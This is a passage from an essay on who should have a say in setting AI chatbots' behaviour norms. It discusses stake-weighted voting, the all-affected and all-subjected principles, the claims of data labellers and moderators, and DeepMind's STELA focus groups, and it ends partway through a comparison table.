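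Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem makes the task harder, because it requires measuring each person's stake in every pair of options separately. Someone may care a great deal whether a chatbot gives calorie targets but not care which of two warnings comes with them. Ten versions of a rule make 45 pairs, so covering 100 people would take 4,500 measurements. Brighouse and Fleurbaey treat the principle as a guideline and don't expect anyone to apply it exactly.

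Rough estimates of people's stakes are sometimes enough. Suppose the five all want a ban on calorie targets, and 40 of the other 95 agree. The ban passes if the five have a stake above 3 each, so a developer doesn't need to settle whether the figure is 5 or 10. If only 20 of the others agree, the stake has to exceed 11, and choosing 10 or 12 changes the result. A developer could calculate this threshold after the survey and check whether reasonable estimates fall on both sides of it.

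Financial stakes raise another difficulty. A company that has built its business on a model could lose millions if a behaviour norm changes, so it seems to have a very large stake. Goodin and Tanasoca, whose view Angell and Huseby discuss, avoid this problem by giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them, as with the ten points in the earlier example. Angell and Huseby object that equal totals can leave people with unequal control over their lives. A blind person who relies on a chatbot all day may have large stakes in ten norms, and would have to divide among them the same voting power that another user can put towards one.

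They answer that a large sum of money need not mean a large interest. An investment may matter less to a billionaire than a traditional way of life matters to the members of a small community. They also think autonomy matters more for people who have little of it. That seems reasonable, but it makes a person's stake depend partly on a view about whose losses matter most, and not only on how much a decision changes that person's life.

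Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept this openly and express it through the function f in their theorem. If f is the square root, someone whose interests rise by 3, from 1 to 4, gets the same weight as someone whose interests rise by 21, from 100 to 121, because the first person starts out much worse off.

Angell and Huseby object that this could give more weight to a slightly disadvantaged person whom a decision barely affects than to a well-off person whose life it transforms. The formula doesn't generally do that. If f is the square root, a fall from 100 to 64 gives a weight of 2, while a fall from 49 to 48 gives about 0.07. It is harder to answer their other objection, that people disagree about justice and whoever chooses f settles part of that disagreement before anyone votes. If an AI company chooses f, a participant who rejects its theory of justice can make the same complaint Christiano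 made about unequal votes.

Voluntary turnout can give more influence to people with more at stake, without anyone having to measure those stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey give the example of a 40 per cent minority with high stakes that wins because enough of the 60 per cent majority doesn't bother to vote. In a population of 100, at least 21 members of the majority would have to stay at home. Open invitations to comment on a rulebook may work a little like this, since people who care are more likely to respond. But people are also more likely to respond if they have free time, read English or trust the company, none of which means they have more at stake.

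### Who writes the question and picks the groups

Even perfectly measured stakes would depend on the question. The five people with eating disorders held 34.5 per cent of the weight when the question was about calorie targets for users like them. Suppose the developer asks instead whether the chatbot should refuse to give calorie targets to anyone, and 30 of the other 95 people need such targets to manage diabetes. If each of the 30 has a stake of 5, the total stake rises to 265, of which the five hold 18.9 per cent and the people with diabetes hold 56.6 per cent. If the question is only about the wording of a warning, everyone might have a stake of 1, and the five would hold 5 per cent. A developer could therefore greatly change a group's power by changing the question, without changing the weighting formula.

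People who benefit from a norm have stakes too. *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry* argues that the main reasons for including people whom a decision harms also apply to people whom it helps. This affects which groups are chosen, because developers and campaigners tend to look for people whom a model might hurt. That search would miss the people with diabetes, who would lose something useful under a general ban.

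If ten of the 95 are parents or partners of people with eating disorders, the developer might give each of them a stake of 5 on the original question. The relatives as a group would then hold 27 per cent of the vote, the same as the five. The relatives might want a much stricter rule than the five do, so recognising them as a group could determine the outcome. The participants can't vote on whether to recognise them without first deciding whose votes count.

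This objection is serious, but it also applies to equal weighting. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that every election has used unequal weights, usually one for each person in the electorate and zero for everyone else. OpenAI's survey gave no weight to people who couldn't read English, whatever their stakes. Equal weights do leave organisers fewer decisions once the sample is chosen. A developer that wants to weight people by their stakes could limit its own discretion by publishing the groups, questions and weights before it sees any answers.

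### Does being affected earn a say?

A deeper objection is that having their interests affected may not entitle someone to anything. Both Warren and Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, discuss an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick. When someone chooses whom to marry, the rejected suitors may be heartbroken, but they should have no vote. Valentini adds that candidates for a university job have more at stake than anyone on the hiring committee, but that it would be absurd to let them vote on the appointment.

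Valentini separates who should decide from how they should decide. Decision-makers should often consider other people's interests, but they can do so without giving those people a vote. She also doubts that any single principle can settle who should decide everything from charitable gifts to elections, because the answer depends on the purpose of each practice. A developer who took this view would ask what a survey is for before deciding whom to include.

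Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2021), in *Why the All-Affected Principle Is Groundless*, examine five reasons why being affected by a decision might give someone a right to take part in it. Three come from the literature (protecting people's interests, self-government and welfare), and two are their own (equal relations and fairness). They conclude that all five fail, and that people should either suspend belief in the principle or keep looking for a better reason. An earlier critique, *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests*, argues that people who appeal to the principle in debates about global democracy don't say clearly enough what is wrong with being affected.

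Warren's 2024 chapter offers a possible reply by basing the principle on social justice and limiting it to essential interests. This deals well with the suitors, because giving them a vote would take away someone else's power to run their own life. The job candidates are a harder case, since a job can matter greatly to a person's development. Warren's basis also resembles self-government, which Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen already rejected, so he needs to show that the link to social justice adds something. Angell and Huseby, who wrote before the 2021 paper, base the principle on personal autonomy and simply assume it is plausible.

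The objection may be weaker against Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem, which supports unequal weights because they lead to better results, whether or not anyone has a right to extra weight. But the theorem assumes that people vote for what is good for them. Angell and Huseby note that a disadvantaged voter with mistaken views could use extra weight to make things worse. Someone answering a survey about a chatbot may also find it hard to predict which rule would help.

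### Being bound and being forced

The all-subjected principle gives rejected suitors no say, because the person who turns them down has no authority over them and doesn't force them to do anything. The principle comes from the old idea that a state owes people a say in its commands if it claims the right to command them and punishes them for disobeying.

Valentini points out that "subjected" can mean two things. A state coerces someone when it threatens sanctions to make them act in a certain way. It exercises authority over someone when it addresses commands to them that people generally treat as binding. A state usually does both, but not always. Goodin gives the example of laws that forbid anyone, anywhere, to counterfeit a country's currency. A forger in a country that refuses to extradite is legally bound by such a law, although the state that passed it may be unable to enforce it. A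 criminal gang, by contrast, can force people to pay without having any legal authority over them.

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh uses the coercion version to argue that foreigners should have a say in a state's border controls, because those controls coerce them. David Miller replies that border controls are not coercive, because they only prevent people from entering one country and leave their other options open. Ludvig Beckman relies on authority instead of force. In a 2016 article, Goodin argued that if being bound by a law is what counts, the all-subjected principle also reaches far beyond a state's borders, because states claim to bind so many foreigners.

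Warren still thinks the principle is too narrow. It was designed for states, and many of the forces that shape people's lives, such as global markets, don't issue commands. It also treats democracy mainly as protection against illegitimate power, whereas he thinks democracy should help people achieve things together.

Another limitation for a developer is that subjection has no obvious measure of degree, since a law either binds someone or it doesn't. Goodin says that both principles concern only who gets a vote, and leaves other questions to other principles. Giving a subjected group more weight than its population share needs a further argument, such as Brighouse and Fleurbaey's.

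### Three people and a model

The two principles give different answers for people who encounter AI systems in different ways. One person may choose to use a chatbot, another may have to claim state benefits through an AI system, and a third may never have used a chatbot that discusses them.

| | Do the model's norms affect them? | Does anyone coerce them? | Does an authority bind them? |
|---|---|---|---|
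| Voluntary user | Yes, often slightly | No | Only through terms of service they accepted |
| Benefits claimant | Yes, often heavily | Yes, if the agency threatens penalties | Yes, the agency does |
| Person discussed | Sometimes heavily | No | No |

People who choose to use a chatbot have a claim under the all-affected principle but hardly any under the all-subjected principle, since they can switch to another chatbot. Some people think this freedom to leave makes a vote unnecessary, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey think it can replace a say only in large, anonymous groups, and only when the decision needn't reflect people's interests in much detail. Chatbot users are such a group, but behaviour norms are full of detail, and a company that loses a customer doesn't learn whether its model was too blunt, too cautious or too expensive.

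These principles may not all apply to a private company's product. Dahl's formula and Goodin's version in Fung and Gray's collection cover only governments. Brighouse and Fleurbaey apply theirs to any decision, including those inside firms. A developer could accept Dahl's version and conclude that it owes its users only a good product.

The benefits claimant has a strong case for a say under both principles. They can't go to a competing agency, the law obliges them to provide information, and a wrong decision could leave them unable to pay the rent. If the agency bought a general-purpose model, the all-subjected principle gives the claimant a say in how the agency uses it, because the agency has authority over them, but perhaps no say in the norms the model's developer wrote. The all-affected principle also gives them a say in those norms, because the norms may determine how readily the model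 treats an unusual claim as fraud. On the proportional view, claimants should have far more weight than casual users when the developer sets such a norm.

The person a chatbot talks about is the hardest case. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells an employer that a job applicant was convicted of theft. The developer doesn't bind or coerce the applicant, so the all-subjected principle gives them no say, although defamation law may give them a remedy. A survey of users would miss them as well. The all-affected principle includes them, but when the developer recruits its sample, nobody knows who the victims will be.

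One solution is to multiply the size of a possible harm by its probability. To use invented numbers, if a false accusation has a stake of 100 and an ordinary person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of suffering one, that person's expected stake is 0.01. A local politician with a 1 in 50 chance has an expected stake of 2, which is 200 times as large. The answer depends on whether past victims are given a stake of 100 or the ordinary person's 0.01. Angell and Huseby leave open whether the all-affected principle should cover actual, probable or merely possible effects.

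### Outsiders at an AI company

William Chan leads a course on AI and democratic values at the University of Cambridge, according to Cambridge Advance Online's *Dr William Chan*. His 2026 article, *The boundary problem of democratising AI in the workplace*, applies the boundary problem to AI companies. He asks whether people outside a company should have as much power as its employees over how it develops and oversees AI, and concludes that outsiders should have some input but not equal power.

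Chan considers four possible grounds for inclusion: having affected interests, sharing an identity with the other members, being subject to the organisation's authority, and improving the results by taking part. He thinks the first is the only one that outsiders clearly meet. Employees have a better claim to an equal say because they share a workplace culture and have to follow orders from senior managers. Chan argues that few people will object to giving outsiders some influence, and companies already invite members of the public to test products, but advocates who want outsiders to have equal power need a much stronger argument than the fact that AI affects everyone.

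He would rather give employees more power over their managers, because he thinks companies often ignore their own ethics staff when profits are at stake. He would also have democratic states control technology companies more strongly, since employees who share in the profits might put profit ahead of safety too.

Chan's case against equal power is strongest if outsiders are asking for full membership, with a vote on everything the company does, which the proportional view doesn't require. Under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle, a benefits claimant could have more weight than a software engineer on a norm about detecting fraud, and no weight on which office the company rents. Chan's point about shared identity is also less persuasive for behaviour norms than for running a company. People who work closely together may agree more easily, but they may agree on a rule that doesn't suit a claimant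 whose circumstances none of them has experienced.

Some people don't fit clearly on either side of his distinction between employees and outsiders. A worker who labels a company's training data may have to follow that company's instructions all day but be paid by a contractor in another country.

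## The claim of the workers who label and moderate data

Companies pay data workers, as researchers call them, to label, rate, write or moderate the material used to build and check AI systems. Some outline pedestrians in photographs for self-driving cars, while others choose the better of two chatbot responses or remove violent posts from social media. Many work from home for online platforms that pay by the task. Others work in the offices of outsourcing companies hired by technology firms. Differences in the work affect how strong a worker's claim is, because someone who labels photographs for a robot vacuum cleaner may have contributed nothing to the chatbot whose norms are in question.

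### A workforce nobody has counted

Nobody knows how many data workers there are. The World Bank estimates that between 154 million and 435 million people do gig work online, and warns that no reliable data exist. That range covers all online gig work, including freelance projects that take weeks, but Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* gives roughly the same range for the number of "data laborers".

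The World Bank's *Can Poor, Vulnerable, and Low-Skilled Workers Also Access Digital Jobs?* gives a narrower figure of 156.4 million microworkers, people who do small online tasks that often take seconds or minutes. This is the upper estimate of 435 million gig workers multiplied by the share who do microwork, 35.9 per cent. The same share of the lower estimate would be about 55 million. Both figures include people who solve captchas or like a brand's posts for money, and they probably miss most employees of outsourcing companies.

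A developer needs to know data workers' share of the population to tell whether it has overrepresented them. A proportional sample of 1,000 people from the world's population would include 7 data workers if there are 55 million of them, and 19 if there are 156 million.

*Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for the German development agency GIZ, describes data workers in countries such as India, the Philippines, Kenya and Venezuela as mostly between 20 and 35 years old, often with degrees. The American union CWA has found poor conditions among data workers in the United States too.

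Pay varies widely for similar work. According to GIZ, contractors in the United States earned about $15 an hour for tasks that supported the development of ChatGPT, while workers in Kenya earned less than $2. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) surveyed several hundred people who work through platforms there and found that they earned an average of $1.22 an hour, slightly more than the $1.01 it gives as the national average. Their monthly average was $59, well below the minimum wage for a full-time job, partly because they worked about 12 hours a week on the platforms. Even so, three in four depended on the money to pay their bills.

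WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) describes a survey that the organisation ran in Kenya with the Data Labelers Association, a workers' group with about 1,100 members. Most respondents earned at least the legal minimum for similar jobs, but only two in ten men and none of the women earned enough to cover their living and working costs. These percentages are rough because only 57 people completed the survey, soon after more than 1,000 workers lost their jobs when Meta ended a contract.

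Some data workers handle horrifying material. The association's vice-president, Ephantus Kanyugi, told AFP (2025) that labellers spend whole days on photographs of corpses and crime scenes, zooming in to trace the outlines of wounds so that an AI system can learn to write autopsy reports. UNI Global Union, an international union federation, surveyed 206 content moderators and interviewed more than 40 workers in six countries for *The People Behind the Screens*. About 81 per cent of those surveyed said their employer needed to do more for their mental health. Because the federation campaigns for moderators, its survey may have reached more of the unhappy ones, and moderators are only one part of the workforce. There seems to be no good estimate of how many data workers handle disturbing material.

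### What data workers have asked for

No known survey or consultation has asked data workers how AI models should behave, although one may exist. Unions and researchers have mostly asked them about their jobs. UNI Global Union's eight proposals include limits on exposure to harmful content, permanent contracts and elected safety committees. WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* describes the association's code of conduct for employers, which covers pay, sick leave and maternity leave.

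Even research that workers direct themselves follows this pattern. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, workers in several countries choose their own research questions and report on their own workplaces. Three members of the African Content Moderators Union co-wrote *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), which studies the industry's size and working conditions. *Data Work in the ILO Platform Labor Convention* (Salim Wagner, Miceli and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a new labour treaty mention mental health explicitly, limit non-disclosure agreements, count training and waiting as paid time, give workers a better way to contest rejected tasks, and let them carry a record of their skills between platforms.

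Joan Kinyua, the president of the Data Labelers Association, co-wrote those recommendations and has come closer to asking for a say over the models. In *Human Capital*, Kinyua (2026) says she wants to know who she is working for and whether the technology is supposed to help people, and that she "might have better feedback" for its makers. She mentions a colleague at Tech for Animals who learns what the AI is for and takes part in decisions. But when she imagines being queen for a day, she talks about normal hours, holidays, and pay that covers hospital bills.

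This means that anyone who claims to know which norms data workers want is guessing. But it doesn't prove that the workers have no interest in behaviour norms. People who can't pay the rent will probably ask for higher wages first, and people who don't know which product they are working on can't easily object to its rules.

### Making the model and taking orders

Data workers helped to make the models, but that alone may not entitle them to a say in how the models behave, because work usually earns people pay and decent conditions rather than power over others. Bricklayers who build a courthouse, for example, should get a fair wage, but they don't get a say in the verdicts. GIZ's report describes how technology companies keep most of the value that data workers create. That is a strong argument for paying the workers more, but not yet for letting them decide what a chatbot tells a teenager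 about dieting.

It would also be hard to measure each person's contribution. Pay is a poor measure because it would give an American contractor at least seven times as much say as a Kenyan doing similar work. Hours of work would be fairer, but a developer would have to exclude hours spent on unrelated products. The people whose books and forum posts the model learned from also contributed, without pay. And if a grader model takes over the raters' job, as in Constitutional AI, data workers contribute less to new models, and on this argument should have less say.

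A better version of the argument concerns responsibility. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli describes meeting Syrian refugees in Bulgaria who were labelling satellite images for drones. Someone who has fled a war has good reason to care whether their work will help to fight another. An Egyptian worker told Raymond and colleagues about refusing tasks that went against their morals. But workers can refuse on moral grounds only if they know what a task is for. Participants in GIZ's African consultation said workers often don't, and none of the workers UNI Global Union spoke to had been told by their employer what their labelling was for. People who have helped to build a system therefore have a good claim to know its purpose and to refuse the work without losing their jobs. If enough of them refused, the company might have to change its plans, but the workers would still have no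 special right to write the model's rules.

Advocates of workplace democracy apply the reasoning behind the all-subjected principle to firms. Like states, managers give orders, and they can punish disobedience with dismissal, which is serious for anyone who can't easily find another job. So workers should share power over the people who direct them, for example through elected works councils, board seats or ownership of the firm.

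Data workers fit this argument well, because many of them work under unusually close control. GIZ describes cameras, software that times each decision, and accuracy targets of 98 or 99 per cent. The outsourcing company signs the contracts, but according to UNI Global Union, the technology company largely determines the training, review policies, tools and performance targets. Managers at the outsourcing company therefore can't change the most important rules, so a works council there would achieve little unless it could also influence the technology company. Workers who have complained or tried to organise have sometimes faced threats to move the contract to another country.

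It is less clear how large that say should be. Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff and uses 20,000 data workers through contractors. With one vote each, the data workers would have 80 per cent of the votes. If votes were proportional to hours worked, and data workers averaged 10 hours a week while staff worked 40, the data workers would have half. If only people on the developer's own payroll could vote, they would have none. An argument based on authority also stops covering people when their contracts end, which for many data workers happens every few months.

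Workplace democracy gives people a say over the orders they receive, and most behaviour norms are not orders to data workers. Some are both, since an instruction such as "prefer the response that presents both sides" tells a rater what to do and, after training, becomes a norm for the model. But the rater follows it for one shift, while it affects users for as long as the model is in service. Without deciding whether the model should present both sides, raters could still bargain over the pace of the work, the wording of confusing instructions and the right to skip a task.

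### Harm and first-hand knowledge

Harm to workers can also justify giving them more say over the content of the norms, because the norms can affect how much disturbing material they see, and the people who set the norms may never see that material. Suppose a developer wants its model to recognise violent images, and has three people label each of 10,000 images as acceptable or unacceptable. That makes 30,000 viewings. If the developer switches to five grades of violence, the labellers might disagree about 2,000 images, and having two more people look at each of those would add 4,000 viewings. Moderators described a similar problem to UNI Global Union. They had to turn off a tool that blurs violent images, because clients' detailed labelling policies required them to see exactly what was in each picture.

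One could reply that the company should reduce the harm instead of giving the workers power over the rule, for example by limiting time on violent material, paying for independent therapy and letting people switch to other tasks. Two moderators interviewed by the federation could already switch off the worst content, but when they did, they often got little or no work and weren't paid for that time. Better safeguards would weaken the argument from harm but not remove it, since somebody would still have to look at the images that remain.

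The argument from knowledge is that data workers see a model's mistakes first. A rater may read hundreds of responses a week and notice that a model keeps giving the same bad advice, or that an instruction makes no sense for a particular country. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) describes Aman, a moderator from Ethiopia's Tigray region who reviewed posts about the war there. An automated system flagged large amounts of ambiguous material and required quick yes-or-no decisions, although hate speech can be hard to tell from news reporting in a war. Someone from Tigray might well understand those posts better than the people who wrote the policy.

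This knowledge is limited because a worker who spends 20 seconds on each item sees the mistake but not what happens afterwards. A rater can notice that a model has misread a benefits claim without knowing what it was like for the claimant to go without the money. Many data workers also never see a model's output, because their job is to draw boxes on photographs. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argued that knowledge doesn't entitle experts to extra votes, and the same applies to data workers.

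Still, companies don't seem to listen well to these workers. GIZ reports that workers' concerns often get lost in layers of management. The research organisation SOMO cites media reports that workers improving Google's Gemini models lost their jobs after raising concerns about pay and conditions. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues complain in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research* that workers' voices are largely missing even from research about them. A developer that wanted to learn what raters know could protect them from retaliation and pay them to report faults, without giving them extra weight in a vote.

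### The power raters already have

One possible objection to overrepresenting data workers is that raters already influence models far more than the public does. Participants in OpenAI's 2025 survey ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts. Each ranking contains six pairwise comparisons, so one person could supply at most 120. A rater who made 30 comparisons an hour for 100 hours would supply 3,000, and the company would use them to train the model directly.

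Raters also have a lot of room for judgement, which Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. They used two public datasets, one from Anthropic and one from a group at Peking University, in which people had chosen the better or safer of two responses. They also used 21 principles from the Collective Constitutional AI project, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty. For each pair of responses, they had the language model GPT-4o decide which response fitted each principle better, or whether the principle favoured neither.

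The pairs fall into three types. The principles agree if at least one favours a response and none favours the other. They conflict if they favour different responses, as when helpfulness favours "take an aspirin" and a principle about referring people to experts favours "see a doctor". In the third type, no principle favours either response. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs, and the rater then had to decide which mattered more. When the principles agreed, raters still chose the response that no principle favoured 28.9 per cent of the time in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4 per cent of the time in the general ratings in the other dataset.

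Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which may be too harsh. The raters had never seen the 21 principles, so they weren't disobeying them, and Anthropic had largely let its raters use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. Some raters may have had good reasons that the list left out, some may have been tired, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs. But the figures show that a short list of principles leaves many decisions to the raters.

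The researchers then used the conflicts to estimate how much importance raters gave each principle, applying the Bradley–Terry formula to principles instead of responses. In Anthropic's harm-avoidance dataset, the principles of rejecting cruelty and avoiding racism and sexism ranked near the top, while helpfulness and free speech ranked near the bottom. To see whether training preserved these priorities, the researchers measured the percentage of pairs of principles that a model put in the opposite order from the raters. Identical rankings score 0 per cent, reversed rankings score 100, and random rankings average 50.

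Reward models trained on the ratings scored between 14 and 21 per cent, so they had learned the raters' priorities fairly well. But the language models trained with those reward models scored between 44 and 71 per cent, about as badly as a random ranking, so most of the raters' priorities had been lost by the last step. Both language models were small, and a large developer's methods might preserve more, but it would be rash to assume that raters' values reach the finished chatbot just because they produced its training data.

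A more basic problem with treating ratings as a form of power is that a company that gives raters detailed guidelines and checks their answers is, in effect, collecting its own opinions. Suppose a worker labels 1,000 posts under a 98 per cent accuracy target and thinks the guidelines give the wrong answer for 50 of them. If the worker labels those 50 honestly, they will score at most 95 per cent. GIZ reports that bonuses can make up 50 to 70 per cent of pay and that workers can lose them for missing a target, so most people in this position will give the expected answer. The dataset will then show almost complete agreement with a policy the worker thinks is wrong in one case out of twenty.

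Testimony from moderators suggests that the pressure is real. One Kenyan worker told AlgorithmWatch that even small disagreements with automated quality checks could affect bonuses, shifts and job security. Aman said that the ambiguous posts about Tigray lowered his team's scores and bonuses. According to UNI Global Union, some companies made moderators who had made a mistake rewatch the same disturbing material until they reached the decision the company considered correct.

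These accounts and the finding that raters have wide discretion describe different jobs. Someone who chooses the better of two chatbot responses with few instructions can express their own values, while someone who sorts posts under a detailed policy mostly can't. Even with loose instructions, a developer can shape the results by choosing the raters. Buyl and colleagues note that OpenAI once used agreement with its own researchers as one of four criteria for selecting labellers. If only people who already agree with the company get the job, letting them use their own judgement adds few new opinions. A developer may reasonably treat such ratings as an extension of its own judgement, but it shouldn't then count them as giving the workers a say.

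A developer could find out where its workers disagree with its guidelines by having them rate the same responses twice, first under the guidelines and then by their own standards, and comparing the ratings. The second round would be anonymous and would not affect their pay.

Data workers would probably disagree with one another too. In the Egyptian survey, 76 per cent were men and 74 per cent were under 35, while the World Bank's survey of a large international platform found that 55 per cent were men. A moderator from Tigray and a graduate in Cairo who transcribes recordings may have little in common beyond the way they are paid. Extra places for data workers could also unintentionally skew a sample. If 200 of 1,000 places went to a group that was 76 per cent men, and the other 800 people were evenly split, the whole sample would be 55 per cent men. The developer would also find it hard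 to recruit a fair cross-section of data workers, because there is no list of them to draw from.

### Three kinds of norm

How much these disagreements matter depends on the norm. Data workers probably agree more about unpaid waiting time than about elections, and their claim to a say is strongest where the norm concerns their own work. Companies increasingly use automated systems to score workers. If a language model does the scoring, someone has to decide whether it should mark a worker wrong when the guidelines are ambiguous, and whether it must explain its decision. Someone also has to decide what a chatbot should tell users who ask who labelled its training data. The public has little at stake in most of this, but the workers' pay can depend on it. The workers are also under the company's authority and know from experience where automated scores go wrong.

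For these norms, bargaining makes more sense than a survey. Teleperformance, an outsourcing company with about 490,000 employees, signed a global agreement with UNI Global Union in 2022, and its moderators in Colombia have since won a collective agreement. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, adopted a treaty on platform work by 406 votes to 8. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) says the treaty covers data labelling and content moderation, and protects collective bargaining even for workers who are not employees. The treaty also gives workers the right to request a written explanation and a review, with appropriate human involvement, when an automated decision seriously harms their work. Governments still have to ratify it, and the United States voted against it. But a rule that a model must be able to explain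 why a task was rejected would fit the treaty well, and a union could reasonably ask for a veto over any system that scores its members without such an explanation.

Rules about content that workers have to view or rate are harder, because other people have strong claims too. Labellers for the AI system that writes autopsy reports have to look at the corpses, but pathologists, courts and bereaved families also care how the system behaves. Stake-weighted voting, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle recommends, would give each labeller a great deal of weight but might give the labellers as a group very little. Suppose 50 labellers have a stake of 20 each in a rule about graphic images, and a million users have a stake of 0.01 each. Each labeller's vote would count 2,000 times as much as a user's, but the labellers would hold only 1,000 of the 11,000 votes, or about 9 per cent.

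Extra votes would therefore protect the workers less than a limit on how much they have to see. They could negotiate a maximum number of graphic images per shift, and the developer would have to choose a rule it could train the model to follow within that limit. The workers should also have more places in any discussion of the rule than their numbers would give them, because they can explain what a change would require people to look at. But if the limit holds, it is hard to see why they should decide how much detail a pathologist gets.

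None of the four arguments justifies giving data workers more say than anyone else on unrelated matters such as political balance or the use of emojis. A rater may notice that instructions about "both sides" are written for two main parties and make no sense in a country with nine. The developer should fix the instructions, but the rater's own politics shouldn't count for more as a result. A moderator in Nairobi has the same claim to a place in the sample as a teacher there, even if one wants a chatbot to give straight answers about elections and the other wants it to stay neutral. Equal treatment would still be an improvement for many data workers. Anthropic's 2023 exercise was open only to Americans, and OpenAI's 2025 survey included some people in Kenya but only those who could read English.

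## The claim of groups that know the harms first-hand

People who have lived with a harm may notice problems in a model's responses that others miss. A data worker may see that a chatbot has given a benefits claimant bad advice, but the claimant knows what following it led to. Peer specialists use their own experience of mental illness to support others. In *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026), one warned that terms like "suicidal ideation", which a doctor might choose because they sound neutral, can be triggering and make people disengage.

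A developer that wants norms to prevent harms needs people who can spot them. If those people make up 1 per cent of the population, a proportional sample of 1,000 will include about ten, and perhaps none of them will have experienced a particular harm. On this argument, the developer should recruit more of these people because it will learn more.

The argument that a group should get extra places because of what its members know is different from the argument that including them is fair. *From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues, 2025) uses the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term "epistemic injustice" for wrongs done to people as knowers, for example when others misrepresent their experience. Ignoring someone can wrong them even if they would have told the developer nothing new. But the argument from knowledge gives a group extra places only if its members know something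 the developer can't easily learn elsewhere. It also applies to people nobody has wronged, such as parole officers, who know things about parole that a developer doesn't.

### Perspectives and standpoints

Standpoint theory gives a reason to expect useful knowledge especially from marginalised groups. Feminist scholars developed it in the 1970s from the Marxist idea that workers are better placed than owners to understand capitalism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* lists three main claims: what people know depends on their social position, marginalised people are better placed to notice some things and ask some questions, and research, especially on power, should begin with their lives. In an example from Terri Elliot, one person walks up to a building and sees an entrance, while another, who uses a wheelchair, sees a stack of stairs and no ramp.

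People with less power also often have to understand those with more. Māori people had to learn English to survive colonisation, but the colonisers didn't have to learn Māori. Similarly, someone on parole has to predict what a parole officer will do, while the officer can do the job without knowing much about the parolee's life.

Belonging to a group doesn't automatically make someone an authority on it. Standpoint theorists distinguish a perspective, which people have because of their social position, from a standpoint, which they achieve by working with others to understand and resist what holds them back. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) applies this distinction to labelling data and writing rules for models. For example, a Black woman with the relevant standpoint may recognise that "strong Black woman", which sounds like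 praise, can be a harmful stereotype. People outside a group can also reach its standpoint, but only by working with its members.

People still learn a good deal from their social position alone. Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, give the example of a disabled woman who knows which buildings in her city are accessible because she gets around on a scooter. A developer that wants to know where ramps are missing could recruit scooter users, but it might do better to ask a disability campaign why the city keeps approving buildings without them.

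*Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) suggests that recruiting people with direct experience of a topic may not be enough to change harm ratings. In its experiment, 104 people in the United States and Canada rated how harmful ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half had direct experience of the topic, such as migrants who rated posts about immigration. These participants found the posts more relevant to their own lives, but their harm ratings did not differ significantly from those of the other participants.

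Before rating, some participants, with and without direct experience, discussed their lives with an AI model. The model turned each conversation into a short first-person story that the participant kept at hand. Their harm ratings averaged 3.12, compared with 2.78 for people who did not do this. The experiment was small and used posts designed to divide people, and a higher rating isn't necessarily more accurate. But a developer that recruits migrants and gives them a standard rating form may learn little of what they know.

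Critics of standpoint theory, including Helen Longino and Susan Hekman, object that if all knowledge depends on social position, nobody has a neutral position from which to judge that marginalised standpoints are better. This problem matters more for judging whether a reply was condescending than for questions that events can settle, such as whether a chatbot's advice led to someone's arrest.

### Google DeepMind's focus groups

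*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to turn such knowledge into behaviour norms. Between December 2022 and March 2023, the Google DeepMind researchers ran eight online focus groups with 44 people from four US communities: 12 women, 9 Latina/o/x people, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. They chose historically marginalised communities from which they could feasibly recruit. Each community had two groups of four to six people, which met for 90 minutes, and each participant earned $150.

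The researchers first asked four experts to list themes in hateful or toxic language about the communities. They then had a language model play both a user and a chatbot, producing hundreds of conversations on each theme, and chose six to ten conversations for each session. They looked for ambiguous cases and avoided very toxic ones, partly to protect participants and partly because obvious cases would give them little to discuss.

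Before each session, participants rated the chatbot's replies from "not appropriate" to "fully appropriate" and explained why. They then discussed each conversation with a moderator and rated it again. The first group from each community also said which themes were missing, and the researchers used their suggestions to prepare for the second group.

Two researchers separately drafted rules from participants' comments and then compared notes. For example, a comment that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. The researchers kept rules that only one of them had drafted, and they merged similar rules from different groups. Experts checked the wording against what participants had said. This left 38 rules.

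Bergman and colleagues compared these with the published rules for three models: Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They sorted all the rules into ten categories, sometimes placing one rule in several. The table gives each category's share of the total for seven of the ten:

| Category | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | Focus groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
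| Honesty about being an AI | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% | 10.6% |
| Human rights | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Impartiality | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Helpfulness | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Humility | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Factual accuracy | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 10.6% |

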